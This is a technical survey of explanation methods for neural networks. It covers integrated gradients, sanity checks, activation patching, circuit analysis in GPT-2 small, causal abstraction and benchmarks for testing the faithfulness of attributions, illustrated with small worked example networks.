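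Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on explaining language models, lists padding tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. It also describes a 2024 method, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, which replaces the straight line from baseline to input with a path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words. This should reduce the reliance on meaningless inputs, although the user still has to choose a baseline.

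### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps do not depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained, and compared the new saliency map with the original at each stage. A map that stays the same throughout cannot be showing what the network learned in training.

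The gradient maps changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of an image network to make a coarse map of important regions. The maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed almost the same. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

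With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores remained similar. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began, because the signs changed. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, so even random gradients produce a map with the shape of the picture.

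In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The integrated gradients maps for these networks still showed the shape of the input, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for explanations of a network trained on the true labels.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had both helped to invent integrated gradients, had already objected to an earlier version of this work in *A Note about*. They noted that about 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, and that with a black baseline these all get a score of 0 from any network. The shared zeros make two maps look highly correlated even if the rest is random. When they ignored signs but counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, the same as multiplying the picture by random numbers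 would give. Their objection to the numbers is convincing, but they agreed that the visual problem needed more work, which matters because most people who use saliency maps judge them by eye.

Similar maps may also result from the choice of images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps do not prove that the method ignores the model. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which the right map was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. This shows that Guided Backprop can reflect what a network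 has learned, but the concern remains for ordinary photographs, where it produced nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that the randomisation test should not be used to rank methods. A map of pure random noise scores extremely well because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common, so the test favours noisy methods, including the plain gradient. Even a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised, because a pixel that the lower layers ignore cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do. In a network with skip connections, randomising one layer left many of the outputs strongly correlated with the originals. Guided Backprop also did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients in the paper's tests that blurred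 parts of the image.

Binder and colleagues' argument about the lower layers does not explain why Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when every layer was randomised. The test is best used to flag methods that give nearly the same map after the network is fully randomised. A changed map is only weak evidence in a method's favour, because noise would change too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test in roughly this way, as one diagnostic among several. SplitLRP, one of the methods it examined, ranked pixels almost identically before and after randomisation, but only the last three layers had been randomised, so Binder and colleagues' objection may explain part of the similarity.

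Deep SHAP inherits a related weakness from DeepLIFT: it can explain two networks differently even when they compute the same function. The gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and exact SHAP values avoid this because they depend only on that function. Sarpong and Commey list the standard version of DeepLIFT as avoiding it too, but Sundararajan and colleagues had already given a counterexample with two equivalent networks.

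### Gradients in current language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Explaining a whole answer therefore requires a set of scores for every output token. For a 200-token answer, the plain gradient takes 200 backward passes, and integrated gradients with 50 points takes 10,000. The analyst then has to combine the results, and Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that noise can accumulate over the steps.

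Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. In each layer, attention multiplies a list of numbers for each earlier token by a weight and adds up the results. Attention weights alone are a poor explanation, because a token can have a large weight while the information it supplies has little effect on the output. Grad-ELLM therefore scores input token i in a layer as

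max(0, Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · v_ic)

Here v_ic is the c-th number in token i's list, and λᵢ is the token's weight. w_c is the gradient of the next token's score, before conversion to a probability, with respect to the c-th number in attention's combined output. The method adds each token's scores across the chosen layers and repeats the calculation for each new token. It needs no extra forward runs, unlike methods that remove input tokens one at a time.

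Two details of the formula limit what its scores can show. In place of the weights the model used, which tend to be concentrated on a few tokens, Grad-ELLM uses the λᵢ, which are smoother but based on the same comparison between tokens. It also replaces negative totals with zero, so a token that pushed the model away from its answer can get the same score as one that had no effect. In tests on versions of Llama and Mistral, two families of open-weight language models, Grad-ELLM did well on one measure of faithfulness, but no method was consistently best on the other.

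Grad-ELLM takes gradients with respect to values inside the model and also follows them back to the prompt. Researchers can use similar gradients to estimate the effect of replacing internal values without making each replacement separately.

Older gradient methods remain in use on language models. The Inseq library, which Bau Lab teaches, applies the plain gradient, integrated gradients and LIME to models such as Llama, and can score each step of an answer separately. Bau Lab advises students to test a high score by changing the input. If "France" scores highly when the model names Paris as the capital, replacing it with "Italy" should change the answer to Rome.

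## Causal interventions inside the model

Changing "France" to "Italy" in a prompt can show whether a model's answer depends on the country, but not how the model gets from the country to its capital. Bau Lab makes the same distinction between attribution, which concerns the inputs a model used, and circuit analysis, which concerns what it did with them. Input scores cannot show how a model computes its output, because two models can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently.

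Two hypothetical networks both compute the sickness score. Each has hidden units, which hold intermediate values between the input and the output. An AND unit is 1 if the patient has both symptoms, an XOR unit is 1 if the patient has exactly one, and each is 0 otherwise.

Subtracting network: 5u + 5v − 8·AND

Sorting network: 5·XOR + 2·AND

The subtracting network gives 5 points per symptom and subtracts 8 if the patient has both. The sorting network gives 5 points to a patient with only one symptom and 2 points to a patient with both.

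| Patient | Output of either network | Subtracting network with AND off | Sorting network with AND off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One symptom | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both symptoms | 2 | 10 | 0 |

LIME and SHAP work from the outputs, so they give the two networks identical scores, apart from sampling noise. Interventional SHAP also intervenes, but only on the inputs. Gradients may not distinguish the networks either. If the networks calculate AND as uv and XOR as u + v − 2uv, both networks compute 5u + 5v − 8uv for every value of u and v, including those between 0 and 1, so their gradients with respect to u and v are identical.

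Switching off the AND unit distinguishes the two networks. For the patient with both symptoms, the output rises from 2 to 10 in the subtracting network, where the unit was lowering the score, and falls from 2 to 0 in the sorting network, where the unit was supplying the whole score.

### Removing a component

Switching off a unit is called ablation. It raises the same problem as removing a feature, because the analyst must choose a replacement value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average over a data set, and resampled ablation uses its value on another input.

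In the clinic where a quarter of the patients have both symptoms, the AND unit averages 0.25. Mean ablation therefore changes the patient's output to 8 in the subtracting network and 0.5 in the sorting network. In the subtracting network, resampling the unit's value from a random patient gives 10 three times out of four and 2 otherwise, which also averages 8. The two methods agree on average because the output depends linearly on the unit. They can differ in a deep network, where later layers respond non-linearly.

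The AND unit never takes the value 0.25 in normal use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mention this in *MIB* as the usual argument for resampling, which gives a component only values it actually takes. They also tested "optimal" ablation, which uses a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

### Copying a value from another input

Activation patching replaces a component's value with the one it had on a particular second input, chosen to differ from the first in a known way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that knows where landmarks are. *PatchLens* (2026) describes such an experiment as two prompts and three runs:

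1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activation (the internal value) of the chosen component.
2. Run it on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record its normal answer, "Rome".
3. Run it on the target prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one.

If the answer changes to "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers usually measure the change with a logit difference, which here would be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A logit is the model's score for a possible next token before the model converts the scores into probabilities. This difference can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.

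The choice of prompts partly determines what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues point out that when a model has to pick the right one of two names, replacing a name in the source prompt with a random one tests how the model distinguishes the right name from a random name, rather than from the other name in the sentence. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Nanda in which results also varied substantially with the measure and the patching method.

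Patching can show that a value is enough to change the answer in a particular context, and ablation can show that the model needed a component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires both kinds of evidence for a claim about a mechanism, along with evidence that a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour and that the effect holds on new examples.

### Estimating patches from gradients

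Exact patching takes a separate run for each component, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, and a large model has many components and far more connections between them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_target) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is a component's activation and m is the measured quantity, such as a logit difference. The gradient comes from the unmodified run on the target. The formula needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass. This is the same idea as gradient times input, applied to internal values.

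In the subtracting network, replacing the AND unit's value with the 0 it has for a patient with only a fever gives an estimated change in output of (0 − 1) · (−8) = 8. The estimate is exact because the output is linear in the unit.

The gradient estimate can be wrong when the output is not linear between the two values. Suppose a hidden unit z counts the symptoms and the network outputs the smaller of 1 and z. For the patient with both symptoms, z is 2 and the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of replacing z with a healthy person's value of 0 is 0. The true effect is −1. If the patient's value of 2 is instead copied into the healthy person's run, the gradient is 1 and the estimated effect is 2, but the true effect is 1.

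As integrated gradients does for flat regions, averaging the gradient between the two values of z gives the true effect in both directions. Mueller and colleagues averaged over five points. Any version of the estimate can serve as a filter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using it to find promising components and then checking them with exact patches.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

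A circuit is a set of components and connections that together perform a task. One of the most studied is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the model completes sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Makelov and colleagues report that the model assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the other on more than 99% of such prompts, and that the average difference is 3.5 logits, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely.

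The circuit consists mainly of attention heads, the parts of a layer that each fetch information from earlier tokens. Four "S-Inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal to ignore the first or second name, whichever the sentence repeats. "Name Mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

Makelov and colleagues tested the position signal with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first. If the account is right, inserting the signal from one prompt into the other should make the Name Movers copy the wrong name. When they replaced the entire residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) just after layer 8 with its value from the other prompt, the model chose the wrong name in 54.8% of cases.

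They then replaced only one direction in the stream, a single weighted combination of its 768 numbers. They found it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to search for directions whose replacement has a desired effect. Replacing it changed the answer in 74.8% of cases, more often than the full replacement did, probably because DAS had optimised the direction for that purpose. They also derived a direction from the Name Movers' attention, without training it on the model's answers. Replacing that one still changed the answer in 45.1% of cases, which is evidence that the signal is not just a product of the search.

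Circuit descriptions usually combine effects measured one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much this can miss. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in the activations of two components, and the second activation depends linearly on the first. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but single patches determine only seven combinations of them. With five components, single patches determine 16 combinations of 56 coefficients. The missing terms matter only when both components depart from their usual relationship, which never happens with single patches.

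In recordings from GPT-2 small and two larger models, single patches partly detected interaction terms. But in 171 of 185 cases, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues singled out had a mean-square effect more than ten times as large under joint patches as under single patches.

They then tested the name circuit directly by changing an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover separately and together:

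T = Y(both changed) − Y(only S-Inhibition changed) − Y(only Name Mover changed) + Y(neither changed)

Y is the logit difference, and every unchanged head is fixed at its original output. The formula is the interaction score that gave −8 for fever and cough, applied to two heads. If T is zero, the Name Mover's effect is the same whether or not the S-Inhibition head has changed.

In a typical run, T was only 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts again found small values, in all eight sentence templates. A planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of those heads' values were too close to numerical noise.

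The effects of these heads therefore add up almost exactly when the experimenter sets both outputs. But to measure this, Kadu and colleagues had to block the central step in Wang and colleagues' account, in which the S-Inhibition heads change the Name Movers' output.

### When a network implements an algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a task. Causal abstraction is a theory of what would make a stronger claim true, that the network follows a particular algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from others. Every variable must correspond to its own part of the network, with a rule for translating that part's activations into the variable's value. Changing the part must have the same effect on the output as changing the variable. Parts that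 correspond to no variable may be ignored.

One possible algorithm adds 5 points for each symptom, then subtracts 8 if the patient has both. Its one intermediate variable, BOTH, records whether the patient has both symptoms and is a natural match for the AND unit. We can test the match by running the algorithm on the patient with both symptoms but setting BOTH to 0, its value for a patient with only a fever. The algorithm then outputs 10. If we copy the AND unit's value from the fever-only patient to the patient with both symptoms, the subtracting network also outputs 10, but the sorting network outputs 0, so only the subtracting network passes the test.

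Such a test is called an interchange intervention. It is an activation patch whose result the algorithm predicts, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. With four kinds of patient there are 16 possible pairs. The subtracting network matches the algorithm on all 16. The sorting network matches on 10, or 62.5%, because in those pairs both patients have the same value of BOTH and the swap changes nothing. It fails on all six pairs where the values differ.

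Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling can leave out the input pairs that matter. In one of their tests, which concerns the carried 1 in addition, the model is given 17 + 25, but its "carry" value is replaced with the one from 30 + 47. Nothing is carried in 30 + 47, so the model should answer 32 instead of 42. They include pairs chosen so that the swap should always change the answer.

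### Unnatural states and spare components

Patching can create internal states that no input produces. In the sorting network, copying the XOR unit's 1 from the run for a patient with only a fever into the run for the patient with both symptoms gives an output of 7. No patient scores 7, because the two units are never both 1. The subtracting network's output of 10 also comes from an impossible state, in which the network registers both symptoms but its AND unit is 0.

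In networks this small, the impossible states still give correct information about the weights. A large network has many later layers, which may respond to an unfamiliar state in ways they never do in normal use. Interventions can therefore go off-distribution even when every input is an ordinary sentence.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), produced divergent representations. This happened even when the model's answers changed as intended, so a successful patch does not rule them out.

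*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, checks whether patched activations are abnormal. It measures how many standard deviations a patched activation lies from the average of normal ones, allowing for correlations, and flags distances above 2. It treats a flagged activation as harmful only if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. The fixed limit is questionable for activations with many dimensions. A single normally distributed number lies more than 2 standard deviations from its average about 5% of the time, but for 768 such numbers the typical distance is about 28, so the check would flag nearly every normal activation.

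Networks can also compensate for an ablation. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others on backup components, which are normally inactive on a task but take over when researchers remove another component. The ablation then appears harmless even though the network normally relied on the removed component. Holding the backup at its original value during the ablation would reveal the effect, but the analyst has to know which component to hold.

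### The dispute over dormant pathways

DAS and similar methods patch a direction that may mix many units, and Makelov and colleagues argue that this can create a mechanism the model does not use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. The third carries the signal. Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we patch only the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The difference in the first unit then makes the second unit nonzero, and the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit.

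A similar pattern appeared in GPT-2 small. The eighth layer's MLP, a block of 3,072 units that processes each token separately, had seemed unimportant to the circuit that picks the correct name. Replacing its whole activation at the last token slightly strengthened the model's preference for that name. But patching a single direction in it, found by distributed alignment search (DAS), removed 46.7% of that preference. The effect fell to 13.5% after removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore. Those weights ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions, so a search can exploit many directions that don't affect the model's output.

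Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real signals often lie partly in directions the next step ignores, because nothing in training forces a network to avoid them. Removing the ignored part can therefore weaken a patch on a real signal. When they apply the test to the third unit itself in the three-unit network, the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8.

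That figure depends on the length of the remaining part of the direction, which is below 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch with directions of length 1. After rescaling, the patch on the third unit gives the full 5 again, but so does the patch on the supposedly illusory direction. With or without rescaling, the test does not reveal the illusion in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial in such a small example, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions.

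The disagreement about GPT-2 is more practical. Patching the MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half of a preference is important even if it rarely reverses the answer. They are right that counting only answer changes would miss such a component. But the failure of the whole-block patch is a better reason to be suspicious of the direction, and researchers can compare the two patches without settling what counts as an illusion.

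### Mappings that fit almost anything

DAS searches for mixtures of units because a trained network may not keep a variable in its own unit. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the analyst apply a reversible recoding to the network's activations before matching them to the algorithm. This makes the matching criterion more realistic but also easier to meet.

The sorting network failed the test for the algorithm that subtracts 8. Now replace its XOR unit with a new quantity, N = XOR + 2·AND, which equals the number of symptoms. The network's output can then be written as

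5N − 8·AND

This is the subtracting network's formula. Setting AND to 0 while holding N at 2 sets XOR to 2, a value it otherwise never has, and the output is 10. The sorting network now passes all 16 tests. The recoding is linear and loses no information, but no simple rotation of the two original units would have worked. Whether this network "implements" the algorithm therefore depends on which recodings the analyst allows.

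Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that if the recoding can be any reversible function, almost any network that solves a task matches almost any algorithm for it. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that changing any layer can produce every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

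The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, but their experiments also included networks that could not. They used the name task with Pythia, a family of language models released at many stages of training. A flexible non-linear recoding matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. It also matched, less accurately, fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. Linear recodings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained version of a 410-million-parameter model, which had learned the task.

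Geiger and colleagues accept that a match under an unrestricted recoding counts as implementation in a minimal sense, because an analyst can use it to control the network. They deny that it is always a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find the match, and a contrived recoding is unlikely to do that. Sutter and colleagues also say that their theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs. This argument works better against the theorem than against the experiments, where the recodings also scored well on held-out examples of the same task. A stricter test would use different kinds of examples and a random network as a control.

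The problem remains even if the analyst is restricted to linear recodings. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural, and an extra unit that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but feeds into nothing. Patching along a mixture of the unit and the direction makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, as if the model had learned "the man is" and "the woman are". They then found a linear recoding with this effect in Pythia-1b, a real model that has no such rule.

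### Which methods find the components that matter

*MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests methods for finding circuits and for finding variables. For circuits, Mueller and colleagues have each method rank a model's connections. They then keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, ablate the rest, and measure how much of the model's logit difference remains. The scores below give the average distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best.

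| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Surprisingly, attribution patching did better than the exact patching it approximates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. They also point out that it measures one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Attribution patching also measures connections one at a time, so the number of examples is the more likely reason for the gap.

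In a network trained to contain a known circuit, averaged gradients ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time, worse than a random ranking.

The type of ablation also mattered. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 with values from paired inputs and 0.29 with averages. The benchmark replaces connections with values from paired inputs, which favours the paired-input version.

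For variables, DAS did best overall. One test was to find where Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, stores the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice science question. At the best layer, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 84%, and a selection of ordinary units reached 82%. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many mostly inactive features, reached 67%, which was below the 72% from copying the whole activation. DAS has an advantage here because it trains its directions on the variable being tested, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without reference to that variable.

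No method found convincing evidence of the carried 1 in addition. The best result on Llama 3.1 was 65%, and results on Gemma 2, a smaller model, were at chance. Mueller and colleagues thought the models might have no such variable, or finding it might take a more flexible recoding. In a later competition on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), non-linear methods substantially improved the scores for finding variables. For circuits, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped most.

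Higher scores from more flexible methods are hard to interpret. For example, *Parasite Features* reports that a recoding only slightly more flexible than a rotation could control the carried 1 in Llama 3.1. But when Sutter and colleagues ablated the two dimensions that the recoding used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the loss, but the model evidently could add almost perfectly without the "carry" variable that had passed the test.

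## How faithfulness is tested and how the methods score

Tests of feature attributions can mislead, as the test of the "carry" variable did. Nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network, so researchers measure something observable and assume that faithful scores would do well on it.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests remove features in the order of their scores. In a deletion test, the analyst removes the highest-scoring feature first, then the next, and plots the model's output after each removal. A quick fall leaves a small area under the curve, which is evidence that the explanation is faithful. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is better. Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both curves in 2018 along with RISE, an explanation method that hides random parts of an image.

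Both tests use only the order of the scores. For the sickness patient, removing the symptoms one at a time changes the output from 2 to 5 and then to 0, whichever symptom is removed first. SHAP's +1 for each symptom and narrow-kernel LIME's −2.86 therefore get the same result, as would any other pair of numbers. LIME would do better here on a test that compared each score with the effect of removing that symptom, while SHAP would do better on one that checked whether the scores sum to the output, a condition it meets by construction.

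Removing features also produces inputs unlike the model's training data, so the output may fall even if the missing features did not matter. The score also depends on what replaces the removed features. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, measured the insertion area minus the deletion area for three methods on one image network. The same method ranked first both times, but it scored 0.47 when they replaced pixels with zeros and 0.26 when they blurred them.

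### Judging perturbation by perturbation

If a test removes a single feature and measures the drop in output, a method that scores features the same way is certain to rank first, because it makes the same measurement. Deletion tests that remove more features are less circular, but they still favour methods that perturb the input in the same way as the test.

Møller and colleagues trained a small network, Ra-NEM, to produce rankings that do well on these curves. It scored an average of 0.494 across 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.343 for Grad-SHAP, another name for expected gradients. But it came fifth on one of the four classifiers, where RISE came first.

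Ra-NEM's high average is good evidence that its rankings predict what happens when someone blanks out or blurs pixels. It would take a different test to show that they describe the model in any other sense. Møller and colleagues also measured how much of the image they had to remove before the predicted class changed. Ra-NEM needed 17% on one classifier, against 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients. But this test replaced pixels with zeros, as part of Ra-NEM's training had done, so it is hardly independent of that training. More usefully, Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

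The same problem can arise without any training. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations for networks that label every pixel of a photograph. One method covers each square of a grid in turn and records how far the network's average probability for the target region falls. The paper's deletion test measures the fall in the same probability when the highest-scoring fifth of the region's pixels is covered, and the grid method did best on it. One gradient method was the fastest and gave the most stable maps. Another did best on the insertion test, which tended to favour broader maps.

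A method trained on the measure used to evaluate it can still score well for other reasons. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) describes DiffIG, a variant of integrated gradients whose developers trained part of it this way. In their own experiments, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score with that part switched off. Its good score seems to come mostly from averaging over many paths.

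One way to avoid the circularity is to test the scores on changes that people care about. Bilodeau and colleagues did this by changing each feature slightly, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing.

### Comparison with random rankings

A deletion score means little without a random ranking's score for comparison. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) includes this control. Across 30 series of sales data, hiding inputs in order of their SHAP scores damaged the forecast faster than hiding them in random order, and the difference was statistically significant for all five random choices of SHAP's background data. The SHAP scores therefore contain some information about the model, although beating a random order is a weak test of faithfulness.

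Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations of seven language models by comparing them with random selections of tokens. They kept the 20% of a text's tokens that the explanation scored highest, removed the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with no text. The full text therefore adds 0.28, and the two words preserve 0.22 of that, or 79%. They repeated the measurement with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats.

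The tests covered attention weights and gradients, but not LIME or SHAP. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, the win rate was below 50%, so the explanation did worse than chance. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Most of the shortfalls were small, with only two win rates below 40%, and random rankings would fall below 50% about half the time. The results are better evidence that many of these explanations were uninformative than that they were systematically wrong.

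Even with random controls, the scores depended on what replaced the removed words. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test, filling the gaps with text from other examples instead of deleting the words. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while gradients scored over 83% both times, so the change reversed the ranking of the two methods. On long film reviews the shift usually went the other way, with attention's win rate for the same model rising from 71.3% to 91.8%.

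Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rates with how closely each explanation matched the words people marked as important. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 for all three models they examined, so agreement with people did not predict faithfulness in these models.

A fair comparison must also remove the same amount of input for every method. Two common measures for language models don't, because they use each word's score as its probability of being kept or removed. A method that gave every word a score of 0.9 would keep nine words in ten and preserve most of the prediction, even though its scores would not show which words mattered. Huang and Chan found that, on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also did better on the test of keeping important words, with 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated gradients. Only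 Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, and it kept 62 words.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. After the correction, all the methods beat random scores on average in the test of keeping words, but in the test of removing words, random scores still matched or beat three of the eight methods on each of the two models. The methods beat random scores mainly when the test kept or removed more than half of the words, so it remains doubtful how well they identify the few most important ones.

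Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of models that classify malnutrition in Madagascar's regions in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. For XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, their fidelity score was about 0.62 whether they removed 3 or 82 of the 83 features, and whether they ranked the features with SHAP or LIME. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence, arguing that its output shifts by about the same amount whichever features they remove.

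Another possible explanation, more favourable to the methods, is that the model relied almost entirely on two or three features and both methods ranked them first, so removing another 79 would change nothing. Removing three random features would have distinguished the two explanations, but the audit had no such control.

There is also a problem with the score's formula:

fidelity = 1 − |f(original) − f(features removed)| / |f(original)|

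By this formula, a fidelity near 1 means that removing the top features hardly changed the output, but Ralinirina and colleagues interpret it as a sign that those features matter. For their neural network, fidelity after removing three features was 0.984 for LIME and 0.839 for SHAP, so removing LIME's top three changed the output by about 2% and removing SHAP's changed it by about 16%. They nevertheless conclude that LIME had found important features.

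### Removing features and retraining

Retraining the model is one way to deal with off-distribution inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The analyst removes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new network has seen blanked-out pixels during training, so a fall in accuracy suggests the missing pixels held useful information. Because training is partly random, Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each amount of removal, so the test requires a lot of computation.

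Many popular methods did no better than random scores. The exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of those gradients. Some well-known methods also did poorly in a smaller ROAR experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). When Deep SHAP, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop was used to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the image's pixels were gone.

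ROAR measures what a retrained model can learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original model used. Suppose two columns are always equal and a model reads only the first. A faithful explanation ranks the first column highest. After the analyst removes that column, the retrained model reads the second and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation appears to have failed. Conditional SHAP scores, which credit both columns equally, would do better because removing both does reduce accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone.

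Neighbouring pixels are similarly redundant. If an explanation scatters its top scores across an object, a retrained network can often still recognise the object from the pixels left in between, whereas removing the top-scored pixels of a smooth map removes the whole object. The 2021 experiment supports this. GradCAM's smooth maps scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but the results were similar once the researchers smoothed that method's maps too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that does not retrain the model.

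### Models and data with known answers

Researchers can test faithfulness without removing features by using a model whose important features they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues did this when they measured LIME's recall on small, readable models. Such models have to be simple or artificial, so a method that does well on them may not do as well on a large network.

Data with known answers are easier to obtain, but the model may not use the features that the researcher expects. In the pointing game, for example, an explanation succeeds if its highest score falls on the labeled object. If a model identifies a wolf by the snow behind it, an explanation that correctly points to the snow fails.

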